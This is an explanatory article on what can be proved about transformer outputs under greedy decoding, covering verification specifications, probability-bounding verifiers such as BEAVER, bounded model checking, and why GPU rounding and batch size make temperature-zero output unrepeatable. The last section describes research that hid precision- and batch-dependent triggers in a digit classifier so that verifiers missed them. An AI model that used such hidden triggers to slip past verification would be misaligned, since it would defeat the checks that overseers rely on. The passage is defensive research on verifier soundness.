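# What can be proved about the outputs of transformers under greedy decoding

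## Greedy decoding and what a proof about it must state

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every piece of text that could come next, and a decoding rule uses the scores to choose one. Greedy decoding, the simplest such rule, always chooses the piece with the highest score. The rule is not random, so the model and the rule together form a mathematical function from prompts to texts, and people can try to prove things about that function as they do about a sorting routine. Essentially all large language models in use today are transformers, so the function has a known and fairly regular form.

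### How a transformer produces text

The text first becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Everything after that is arithmetic, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) writes out in a few formulas. The token at position i becomes a vector of d real numbers, the sum of a learned vector for the token, called its embedding, and a vector that encodes the position.

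A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part multiplies the vector at each position i by three learned matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of q_i and k_j, divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The attention output at position i is the average of the values v_j under these weights. Transformers that generate text are usually "decoder-only", meaning that a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Every later position gets the score minus infinity and therefore weight zero.

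The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces negative numbers with zero, then multiplies and adds again. Each part adds its result to its input vector. Real models also rescale the vectors (layer normalisation). Kolaitis and Sengupta leave this out of their formulas but warn that it can drastically change what the architecture can compute.

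After the last layer, the next token depends only on the vector h at the final position. The network computes z = Wh + b, which gives a number z_v, called a logit, for each token v in the vocabulary. One run of the network from text to logits is called a forward pass.

A forward pass yields one token. To generate a whole text, the program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a special end-of-text token. Definitions differ on what the output is if that token never comes. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) leaves the output undefined in that case. In *BEAVER*, a paper on a verifier for language models, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) follow common practice and cap the length at L tokens, so a text that reaches the cap counts as complete even without the end token.

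### From logits to one token

A program that samples its tokens converts the logits into probabilities with the same softmax function, after dividing them by a temperature T > 0:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / (sum over all tokens u of exp(z_u / T))

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
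| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

The probability of A divided by that of B is exp((z_A − z_B)/T), so the speed of the collapse depends on the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. Any positive margin, however small, makes the ratio grow without bound as T falls to zero, and in the limit A has all the probability. Greedy decoding goes to that limit directly:

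x(t+1) = argmax over v of z_v(x(1..t))

Here x(1..t) is the text so far, including the prompt, and argmax returns the token with the largest logit. The softmax is unnecessary because it never changes the order of the logits.

When the margin is exactly zero, the limit doesn't select a single token. With logits 2, 2 and 0, A and B are equally probable at every temperature, so each has probability 1/2 in the limit. Greedy decoding has to be a function, so it needs a rule for ties. Bollig defines argmax as the set of all indices that reach the maximum and then takes the smallest. Any fixed rule would work, but the proof and the program must use the same one, because a different token at a single tie can change the rest of the text.

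Greedy decoding involves no chance, so different claims are worth proving about it than about sampling. Under greedy decoding, the claim "the model never outputs token v" can be either true or false. Under plain sampling it is false for every v, because every token has a positive probability at any positive temperature, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out about temperature scaling. There, one can only bound the probability of v, as Wadhwa and colleagues do at temperature 1.

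Greedy decoding does not always produce the model's most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.30, while the best text starting with B has probability 0.36. A theorem about greedy output therefore applies only to the text formed by choosing the most probable token at each step.

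### What a specification has to fix

In neural network verification generally, a specification is a pair of conditions. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes them as Φ, which defines a region of inputs, and Ψ, which the output must satisfy. A network N meets the specification if Ψ(N(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies Φ. The standard example is an image classifier that must keep its label when the image changes slightly. For a greedy language model, the pair leaves more to specify, because the function being verified is a loop of forward passes, and the number of passes is not known in advance.

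A proof must first state whether it covers one prompt, a finite set of prompts, or all prompts. A finite set can be far too large to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. If the proof covers all prompts, the specification must also give a maximum length or say that there is none. Theorists usually set no maximum. Kolaitis and Sengupta let a transformer take arbitrarily long inputs, as a finite automaton does, whereas a real model has a fixed context window of, for instance, 256,000 tokens. Removing the length limit can make a question undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

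A proof must also state how much of the output its claim covers. A claim about the next token concerns a single forward pass. A claim about the whole text concerns one pass per token, each with all the previously chosen tokens in its input, and proving it requires either a bound on the length or an argument that works without one. For example, the claim that the text ends is true of every model if the output is capped at L tokens, but without a cap it can be hard to prove for even one model.

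A proof must also state the property being proved. Many properties concern the finished text, such as whether it contains a given string, parses as valid code, or ends within 500 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues call the procedure that checks the property an oracle, and require only that it be deterministic, always return an answer, and depend only on the response. A string match qualifies, as does a second language model acting as judge, if it runs deterministically. The paper notes that its guarantees are relative to the oracle, because a property like harmfulness has no complete formal definition. For example, a proof that a toxicity classifier flags no output does not prove that no output is toxic.

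Other properties concern how the model produced the text, for instance that it added two numbers by carrying digits, or that its written reasoning led to its answer. Two networks can produce identical text for every prompt and still differ in these properties, so an oracle that takes only the response as input cannot distinguish them. The specification therefore has to describe the computation inside the network as well.

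Some useful specifications compare two runs. Bollig's examples include fairness (two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender get the same decision) and equivalence (a small network picks the same class as a large one on every input in a set, so it can safely replace the large one on those inputs). Both compare only the argmax, so they suit greedy decoding. Tool support for such claims is recent. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version of the field's standard file format could not express properties that involve several applications of a network. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows a specification to declare more than one network.

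### Proofs, tests and estimates

The claim "the model never outputs token v" can get three quite different kinds of support.

A test runs the model on, say, 10,000 prompts and checks the outputs for v. A single output containing v disproves the claim. If none contains it, the claim holds for those prompts but remains open for all others.

A statistical estimate requires drawing the 10,000 prompts at random from a stated distribution. If v never appears, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3 in 10,000 prompts from that distribution lead to it. This guarantee is about an average, so it gives no assurance about any particular prompt and little against a user who searches for bad ones. Wadhwa and colleagues combine the two kinds of guarantee. They compute proven bounds on the probability of a bad response under sampling for each prompt, then sample prompts to conclude, with 95% confidence, that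 at least 42% of a distribution of adversarial contexts is risky for every model and task they tried.

A proof has to cover every prompt in the specification at once. Occasionally the last matrix is enough for that. The logit of v is z_v = w_v · h + b_v, where w_v is the row of W that belongs to v. Suppose w_v lies exactly halfway between the rows of two other tokens, a and c, and b_v is smaller than the average of b_a and b_c. Then for every vector h

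z_v < (z_a + z_c)/2 ≤ max(z_a, z_c)

and v never has the highest logit, whatever the prompt and however long the text. Any other weighted average of rows, with positive weights that sum to one, would serve equally well. In a model without the constants b, v can still draw level with a and c, and the tie rule decides.

The two weights of one half are a small example of a certificate. Anyone can check them against the matrix with a few thousand multiplications, without running the model or trusting whoever found them. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) likewise requires a "finite, independently checkable artifact" to justify every step a verifier takes.

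A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) let a verifier answer "true", "false" or "unknown". They define it as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. A verifier that searches for weighted averages of rows and otherwise answers "unknown" is sound but incomplete, because v may never win even when no such average exists, if no prompt produces the vector h that it would need. Verifiers that are complete but unsound are common in practice. Szász and colleagues point out that a search for counterexamples that answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexample to find.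 Such a search is unsound because it can miss a counterexample that exists.

Of the two, soundness is what makes a "true" answer trustworthy, and the scoring at VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, reflects this. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, earns nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer. But the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one claiming a violation has to back up its claim, since it can produce an input for the organisers to run. So a tool loses points for a false claim of proof only if a rival finds the counterexample.

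### Three things a claim can be about

The argument about token v assumes that W, b and h are exact real numbers. Whether it also applies to a chatbot on a server depends on which of three objects the claim is about.

Theorists mostly study idealised transformers. Their theorems cover whole families of transformers, with a given number of layers, precision and attention rule, on texts of any length. They often replace softmax attention with hard attention, in which a position reads only the highest-scoring position or positions, although Kolaitis and Sengupta note that only softmax attention is widely used in practice. A proof that no transformer in a family can do a task also applies to every trained network in that family, but a proof that some transformer in the family can do it leaves open whether training ever finds the right weights.

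The second object is one particular trained network, computed in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues call it the theoretical model and write it as f(x; θ), where θ denotes the weights. Existing verifiers are designed to check this object, and the proof about v is also about it.

The third is the running program, which they write r(x; θ, E), where the environment E includes the number format, the hardware and the order of the operations. If that order varies from run to run, r returns a set of possible outputs instead of one. They prove that a verifier with correct bounds on f need not have correct bounds on r. For example, if b_v falls short of the average by less than the rounding error, the computed z_v for the token v may still be the largest. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) therefore states that greedy decoding is deterministic only when the weights, the prompt, the decoding settings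 and the numerical environment all stay fixed. This condition often fails. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), the greedy text changed for 60% of 150 prompts when the system checked four tokens per pass instead of one.

The competition's own rules raised the same difficulty. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this was a mistake because a loosened specification is a different specification, so one tool could correctly prove the original while another correctly refuted the loosened one. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output does so only to within 0.0001, the counterexample still earns its tool full points but can't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise, because their reference run uses finite precision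 and may differ from the real-number function that many verifiers assume.

A proof can also be about the running program. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) built and verified a system that serves language models. Their specification is determinism, meaning that on a fixed configuration, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state must get bit-for-bit identical logits at every output position that both reach. They note that this doesn't require a request ever to finish, or the logits to be the ones the model's definition prescribes. A server that returned the same wrong text every time would therefore satisfy the specification.

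## How argmax changes verification for a single prompt

Verifying a single prompt takes far less computation under greedy decoding, because there is one text to check instead of a distribution of texts, but the result covers only that text.

### One path instead of a tree

Suppose a model writes two tokens and stops. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the second token is x with probability 0.55 or y with probability 0.45. After B, it is x with probability 0.1 or y with probability 0.9.

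| Text | Probability | Is the second token y? |
|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 | no |
| Ay | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 | yes |
| Bx | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | no |
| By | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | yes |

Greedy decoding chooses A and then x. The claim "the second token is y" is therefore false for the greedy output, even though it holds for 63% of samples and for the most probable text, By.

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n possible texts of n tokens, which is about 10^150 for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a length of 32. Greedy decoding produces only one of these texts for a given prompt. Generating it takes n forward passes, and any algorithm that decides the property on a finished text can then check it.

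If generation ends or reaches a length cap, running the model once is enough to prove whether its output meets a specification that covers only that prompt. For a program on real hardware, the proof also assumes that running it again would give the same output. The generated text serves as a certificate, and checking it takes less time than producing it. Since each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, one forward pass over the prompt and the whole text gives the logits after every prefix, and the checker confirms that each token had the highest logit at its step.

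### When greedy decoding and sampling must agree

If a text has a probability above 1/2, greedy decoding outputs it. This is because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. No factor is larger than one, so the product can't exceed its smallest factor, and every factor must be above 1/2. At each step, all the other tokens together have a probability below 1/2, so the text's token has the highest logit.

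The threshold of 1/2 can't be lowered. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.51 or B with probability 0.49, and that A has 100 equally likely continuations while B has only one. The text that starts with B has probability 0.49, but greedy decoding starts with A and outputs a text with probability 0.0051.

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a theoretical paper on models that train on their own judgements, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that greedy decoding can miss a model's most probable text when that text has probability 1/2 or less. They also write that this threshold "precisely identifies" when greedy decoding fails, which is too strong, because greedy decoding can still find the most probable text below the threshold. For example, if every token of a 100-token text has probability 0.9 whatever came before, the text has a probability of about 0.00003 but is still both the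 greedy output and the most probable text.

If greedy decoding picks a wrong token, the right one had probability at most 1/2, because the chosen token was at least as probable and the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Now suppose each prompt has exactly one right answer text. On any prompt where greedy decoding misses it, sampling misses it at least half the time. So over any distribution of prompts, greedy decoding fails at most twice as often as sampling. If sampling gives the right text 99% of the time, greedy decoding gives it on at least 98% of prompts.

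The inequality requires a single right text. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes two small transformers that show why this requirement matters. The prompt lists the edges of two separate chains and names a starting vertex, and the model has to reach the end of the chain that contains it. One transformer walks straight forward along the chain with probability at least 1 − ε. Only one text describes that walk for a given prompt, so if ε is below 1/2, greedy decoding must output that text.

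The other transformer usually steps backward and only occasionally forward. When sampled, it moves back and forth along the right chain until it reaches the end, so it too answers correctly with probability above 1 − ε. But greedy decoding takes the backward step wherever there is one, so it never takes the final step forward and never answers. The correct samples are spread over a huge number of texts, each with at least one improbable step.

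Greedy decoding can output an extremely improbable text. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of generation algorithms, uses the example of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. The most probable outcome is 100 heads, which greedy decoding would output, but its probability is only about 6 × 10^-30. Practically every sample therefore has the property "there is at least one tails", but the greedy output does not. More generally, as Fu and colleagues note, if no token on the most probable path has a probability above α, the whole text of H tokens has a probability of at most α^H.

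### How hard it is to find the most probable text

The survey classes greedy decoding as an approximate search for the most probable text. Exact search is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have none known. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves this with a model built around a logical formula in m true-or-false variables.

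The model writes m bits at random, so each assignment of truth values has probability 2^-m. If the assignment makes the formula true, the text ends there. Otherwise, the model adds one of two equally likely tokens and stops, so each of these longer texts has half the probability. The most probable text therefore contains a satisfying assignment if one exists. Deciding whether one exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

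The same model shows why probabilities of properties are hard to compute exactly. The probability that the text ends right after the m bits is the fraction of assignments that make the formula true, so computing it requires counting those assignments. Greedy decoding avoids this counting. Each of the first m steps is a tie, so the tie rule fixes the bits, and the text ends within m + 2 tokens. A verifier can then check any property of that text, but unless the bits happen to satisfy the formula, the result doesn't show whether other bits would.

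These results concern the worst case over models built for the purpose, and the problem may be much easier for a trained network on an ordinary prompt. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, also stress that the most probable text is hard to find, but the probability of any given text is easy to compute. In an experiment with seven models and six tasks, they drew 50 responses per prompt and kept the most probable one, which often beat greedy decoding on accuracy. On other tasks, the most probable text can be useless. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), cited in the survey, found that exact search in machine translation often returned the empty text.

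### BEAVER: bounds on the probability of a property

A verifier for a sampled model has to bound a sum over the whole tree of possible outputs while visiting only a small part of it. BEAVER, the verifier of Wadhwa and colleagues, stores the visited part in a token trie. Each node represents the text generated so far, and each edge holds the next token and its probability. A node's probability is the product of the edge probabilities on the path from the root.

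The leaves of the trie make up the frontier. Each leaf is a finished text that satisfies the property, a finished text that violates it, or unresolved. An unresolved leaf is either an unfinished text or a finished one that the oracle has not yet checked. The lower bound on the probability of the property is the total probability of the satisfying texts. The upper bound is one minus the total probability of the violating texts.

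At each step BEAVER takes the unresolved leaf with the highest probability. If the text is unfinished, one forward pass gives the probabilities of all next tokens, and each becomes a new leaf. If the text is finished, the oracle checks it, which needs no forward pass. For the two-token model and the property "the second token is y", the run looks like this:

| Step | Leaf chosen | Probability | Action | Forward passes so far | Lower bound | Upper bound |
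|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | 1.00 | expand into A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 0.60 | expand into Ax, Ay | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 0.40 | expand into Bx, By | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | By | 0.36 | satisfies | 3 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 5 | Ax | 0.33 | violates | 3 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Ay | 0.27 | satisfies | 3 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Bx | 0.04 | violates | 3 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The bounds are valid after every step, because each possible text is either a leaf of the trie or a continuation of exactly one leaf. A user can therefore stop early. For example, a user who only wants to know whether the property holds in at least 90% of samples can stop after step 5, when the bounds rule this out.

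Step 4 also finds the most probable text and proves that it is. Adding tokens never raises a text's probability, so no continuation of another leaf can be more probable than By. In general, no text is more probable than the first finished text that BEAVER picks. If that text has probability p and texts have at most n tokens, finding it takes at most about n/p forward passes, since at most 1/p prefixes of each length can have probability p or more. Exact search is therefore practical when the most probable text has a high probability, but in the satisfiability construction p is at most 2^-m.

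Wadhwa and colleagues let BEAVER stop once every unresolved leaf has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance the user sets. They prove that, for any ε, no verifier that starts from an empty trie and expands one unfinished text per forward pass can reach the tolerance in fewer passes. If an unfinished text has a probability above ε, so do all its prefixes. A verifier that leaves such a text unexpanded still has an unresolved leaf above ε, either the text itself or one of its prefixes, so every verifier must expand all such texts to reach the tolerance. BEAVER expands texts in descending order of probability and stops at ε, so it expands only these texts.

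The interval can be wide even when the tolerance is small, because many small leaves can add up. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model in the experiments, the average gap between the bounds on the code task was 0.25 at ε = 0.001 and still 0.15 at ε = 0.0001. Each tenfold cut in ε required five to seven times as many forward passes.

The experiments cover five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 adversarial prompts for each of three safety tasks. A prompt counts as risky if more than 10% of the sampled responses would violate the property. The baseline is a verifier that samples whole responses, checks each distinct one, and adds its probability to the satisfying or the violating side. This verifier is also sound, but it recomputes every prefix it has already processed, and a repeated response adds no probability to either side.

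| Task | Violation | Longest response | Prompts certified risky, relative to sampling | Saving in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | response contains a listed email address from the Enron corpus | 16 tokens | about equal | 13-fold |
| Insecure code | code matches a rule of a security checker | 32 tokens | 1.2 times as many | 1.5-fold |
| Toxicity | a classifier flags the response or any beginning of it | 32 tokens | 7.6 times as many | 4.4-fold |

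The factor of 7.6 in the paper's summary comes from toxicity alone. For Gemma-3-12B, for example, BEAVER certified 281 of the 300 toxicity prompts as risky, while the sampling verifier certified 52. Part of this gap is probably due to the kind of property being checked. If the classifier flags the beginning of a response, every continuation also counts as a violation, so BEAVER can remove a whole branch from the upper bound at once, whereas the sampling verifier subtracts the probability of one full response at a time.

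The earlier abstract by Wadhwa and colleagues gives different figures (3 to 4 times as many high-risk instances) and lists correctness as a task in place of toxicity. That version also required a "prefix-closed" property, which the current one does not.

Verifying a prompt takes about two minutes on the code and toxicity tasks, and nearly half the code prompts remain undecided. Wadhwa and colleagues name length as the main obstacle, since the number of texts worth expanding grows quickly as responses get longer. They also apply the method to answers that follow a fixed chain of thought. These figures are for sampling at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, one token has all the probability at each step, so the algorithm would just run the model, and its bounds would stay at 0 and 1 until the oracle checked the finished text.

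### Bounded model checking and the probability it drops

Model checking is an older way to verify systems that move between states. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to text generation with a tool named LLMchecker. Each state is the text so far, and each possible next token is a transition with its own probability, so generation is a Markov chain. PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) expresses questions about this chain, such as how likely the text is to eventually contain more male than female terms, or to always stay above some readability value. A scoring function turns each text into a number that these questions can refer to.

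The full chain would be as large as the tree, so LLMchecker reduces it. At each step it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α, but never more than k of them, and it stops after L tokens. The probability of all the omitted tokens goes to one terminal state. Storm, a standard model checker, then computes the exact answer for the reduced chain.

In the two-token example with α = 0.6 and k = 2, A alone reaches the threshold, so the tool drops B and sends its probability of 0.4 to the terminal state. After A, the tool keeps both x and y, since both are needed to reach the threshold. The reduced chain gives a probability of 0.27 that the second token is y, but the true value is 0.63. With α = 0.5, the chain keeps only the greedy path, Ax, and gives a probability of zero.

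The result is exact for the reduced chain but only a lower bound for the model, provided the terminal states don't count as satisfying the property. An upper bound must include the probability that went to the terminal states, as BEAVER's upper bound does for the tokens it prunes. The difference can be large, because keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps guarantees only 0.8^5, or 33%, of the total, even when k never takes effect.

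In one experiment, Gross and colleagues tested how likely two Google models are to continue the opening words of *Lolita* with something close to the original. With α = 0.9, k = 5 and five tokens, they report probabilities of 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for Gemma-2B. The true probability for Gemma-7B is at least 0.33, which is a strong finding. But the cut-offs may have dropped 41% of the probability for Gemma-2B, or more where the k limit applied, so the two numbers don't prove that the larger model copies more.

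They also measured the effect of a cut-off directly for Gemma-2B, on a question about male terms in the next two tokens. Raising k from 9 to 32,000 with α fixed at 0.9 changed the answer from 0.004 to 0.005 and increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637. The error was small in that case, but longer texts take a long time to check. Building and checking the chain for five tokens from Llama-2-7b, with α = 0.8 and k = 15, took about nine hours.

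### What a greedy result implies about samples

A greedy run also bounds how often sampled text has the property, with almost no extra computation. The program multiplies the probabilities of the tokens it chooses to get p, the probability that sampling would produce the same text. At least a fraction p of samples have the property if the greedy text has it, and at most 1 − p if it doesn't. In the example, the greedy text Ax has p = 0.33 and its second token is not y, so the second token is y in at most 67% of samples, close to the true 63%. For a long text, p is usually so small that the bound is useless.

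A bound on the probability of violating texts can also prove that the greedy text is safe. If the violating texts have a total probability of at most 0.1 and the greedy text has a probability above 0.1, the greedy text can't be one of them. Without the second condition, the greedy text can be harmful even if BEAVER certifies the prompt as safe in 90% of samples.

A harmless greedy output is weak evidence that rare samples are harmless. If 1% of the sampled responses to a prompt are harmful, greedy decoding may well produce a harmless one every time, but a user who draws 100 samples has a 63% chance of seeing at least one harmful response. Neither an evaluation that runs only greedy decoding nor a proof about the greedy output would reveal this risk.

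At low temperatures the margins give a stronger guarantee. If the margin at some step on the greedy path is m, every other token has probability at most exp(−m/T) at temperature T, so a sample that has followed the path so far leaves it at that step with probability at most (V − 1) · exp(−m/T). Summing over all steps bounds the probability that the sampled text differs from the greedy text. With a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens and a margin of at least 1 at each of 32 steps, the bound at T = 0.05 is about 0.3%, so a property proved of the greedy text holds for a sample with probability at least 99.6%. At T = 0.1, the bound for a single step is already above one, so it guarantees nothing.

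## Why temperature zero is not always repeatable on real hardware

Even at temperature zero, a served model can produce different outputs for the same prompt across runs. Choosing the highest logit involves no chance, but the logits can change slightly between runs. Computers round after every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers.

### Rounding and the order of addition

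Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one. The next number after 1 in this format is 1.0078125, and the hardware has to round anything in between. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 is 0.0043 + 1, which rounds up to 1.0078125.
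- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 rounds to 1 after the first addition and to 1 again after the second.

Floating-point addition is not associative. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 binary digits, both orders give the same result here, but other sums still depend on the order.

Suppose this sum is the logit of token A, and the logit of token B is exactly 1. In exact arithmetic, A's logit is larger by 0.0043. A program that adds in the first order also chooses A. In the second order the two logits tie, so the program chooses B if its tie rule favours B. A real logit is a sum of thousands of products, whose factors come from thousands of earlier sums.

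The gaps between BF16 values grow with the size of the numbers, reaching 0.125 between 16 and 32. Yuan and colleagues show a change in the top token between runs that is consistent with this spacing. In one run, the most likely next token was "know" at 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In another, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The probabilities in the first run correspond to a logit margin of ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32. In the second run, the margin was practically zero.

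### Why the order changes between runs

The forward pass of a language model normally contains no operation whose order depends on which GPU core finishes first. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave identical bits every time. It argues against the common explanation that outputs vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order.

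The batch size changes between runs. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its kernels, the routines that run on the GPU, divide up the work according to the size of the batch. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results, which changes the order of addition. In a second test, Thinking Machines multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows, and got different results for the same row. The server would give the same answers if it received the same requests at the same time, but a single user can't control or even see the other requests.

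Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

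Once two runs produce different tokens, they have different inputs for the next step, so their texts rarely match again. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B and then repeated them under load, with 512 tokens per response. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first mismatch, most requests had close to zero matching tokens before the second.

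The hardware and the number format also affect repeatability. Yuan and colleagues ran four models greedily in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts (two and four), and three batch sizes. The table gives standard deviations across these configurations on AIME'24, a set of competition math problems. For length, they computed each problem's standard deviation and averaged the results.

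| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Length, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

FP16 also has 16 bits but keeps 10 binary digits. The accuracy figures are coarse because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The other models could write only 2,048 tokens, while the reasoning models could also write up to 32,768 and so had many more steps at which a token could flip. FP32 removed the variation on AIME'24, but on MATH500, a larger set, the first model's response length still varied by 139 tokens.

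Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16, in a set-up that was repeatable within each format. Between 49% and 100% of greedy texts changed, depending on the model and the benchmark. For the small model TinyLlama, 59 of 100 mathematics prompts diverged, and at 30 of those divergences the top two tokens had exactly equal logits in BF16. On prompts where both formats agreed, the median margin between the top two logits was about 5.9. The size of the accumulated rounding error did not distinguish the prompts that diverged from those that agreed, so whether a token flipped depended mainly on the margin.

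Different texts can still give the same answer. On a code benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B produced the same text in both formats for only 26.2% of problems, but the two programs agreed on whether they passed the tests for 97.6%. On mathematics problems, however, 19% of its final answers changed between right and wrong. A claim about what a text does, such as whether a program passes its tests, may therefore hold despite rounding differences even when a claim about its exact wording fails, but this depends on the task.

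### The cost of repeatable output

Fixing the order of addition sacrifices some of the optimisations that make GPUs fast. With Thinking Machines' own kernels, generating 1,000 responses took 42 seconds, against 26 seconds for the same server in its default mode. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on a server handling 11 requests. It produced 931 tokens per second in its default mode but 415 when one request required repeatable output, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

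LLM-42 generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in fixed-size windows so that the recomputation always adds numbers in the same order. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the last matching token. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need repeatable output can skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches so that kernels always receive inputs of the same shape, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference on three large models. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more latency for its deterministic kernels. These figures come from each system's developers and use different hardware, loads and baselines, so they don't show how much repeatability slows inference in general.

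A "deterministic" setting does not always make results repeatable. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of two widely used servers, vLLM and SGLang, by comparing complete logit vectors bit by bit. They varied the batch, the way the server divides a long prompt, and its reuse of stored results. They also compared logits computed during generation with logits from a single pass over the finished text. Three of the four configurations had no mismatches on Llama-3.1-8B, but all four had mismatches in every category on Gemma3-4B.

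Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, produced matching outputs in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It also has a two-part machine-checked proof. The first part shows that scheduling and storage always give each GPU kernel the right inputs for a request, and the second shows that the kernel performs the same operations on them in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. The proof relies on the compiler that translates the kernels and on the link between the two parts, but Qin and colleagues did not verify either. Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than both servers' default modes.

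### When a proof about exact arithmetic fails for the program

Many verifiers account for rounding in their own arithmetic, but not in the deployed program's. They compute an interval for each number in the network and round its ends outward, so that the interval is guaranteed to contain the exact value. The value that a deployed program computes can still lie outside this interval. Szász and colleagues prove this with a construction that works even for a sum of four numbers. In FP32, representable numbers just above 2^24 are two apart, so 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24.

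- 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24, added from left to right, gives 2.
- 2^24 + 1 + 1 − 2^24, added from left to right, gives 0.

A verifier that adds the terms in the first order gets the interval [2, 2], which is correct for the exact sum, but a program that adds them in the second order outputs 0.

Szász and colleagues used such sums as triggers in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU, went from 0.11% to 98.11% when the batch grew from one image to ten. All ten verifier configurations they ran on the modified networks missed both the trigger that depended on precision and the hardest of the triggers that depended on the order of addition. No environment in the experiments activated that hardest trigger, but six of the ten configurations also missed an easier one that one environment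 did activate.

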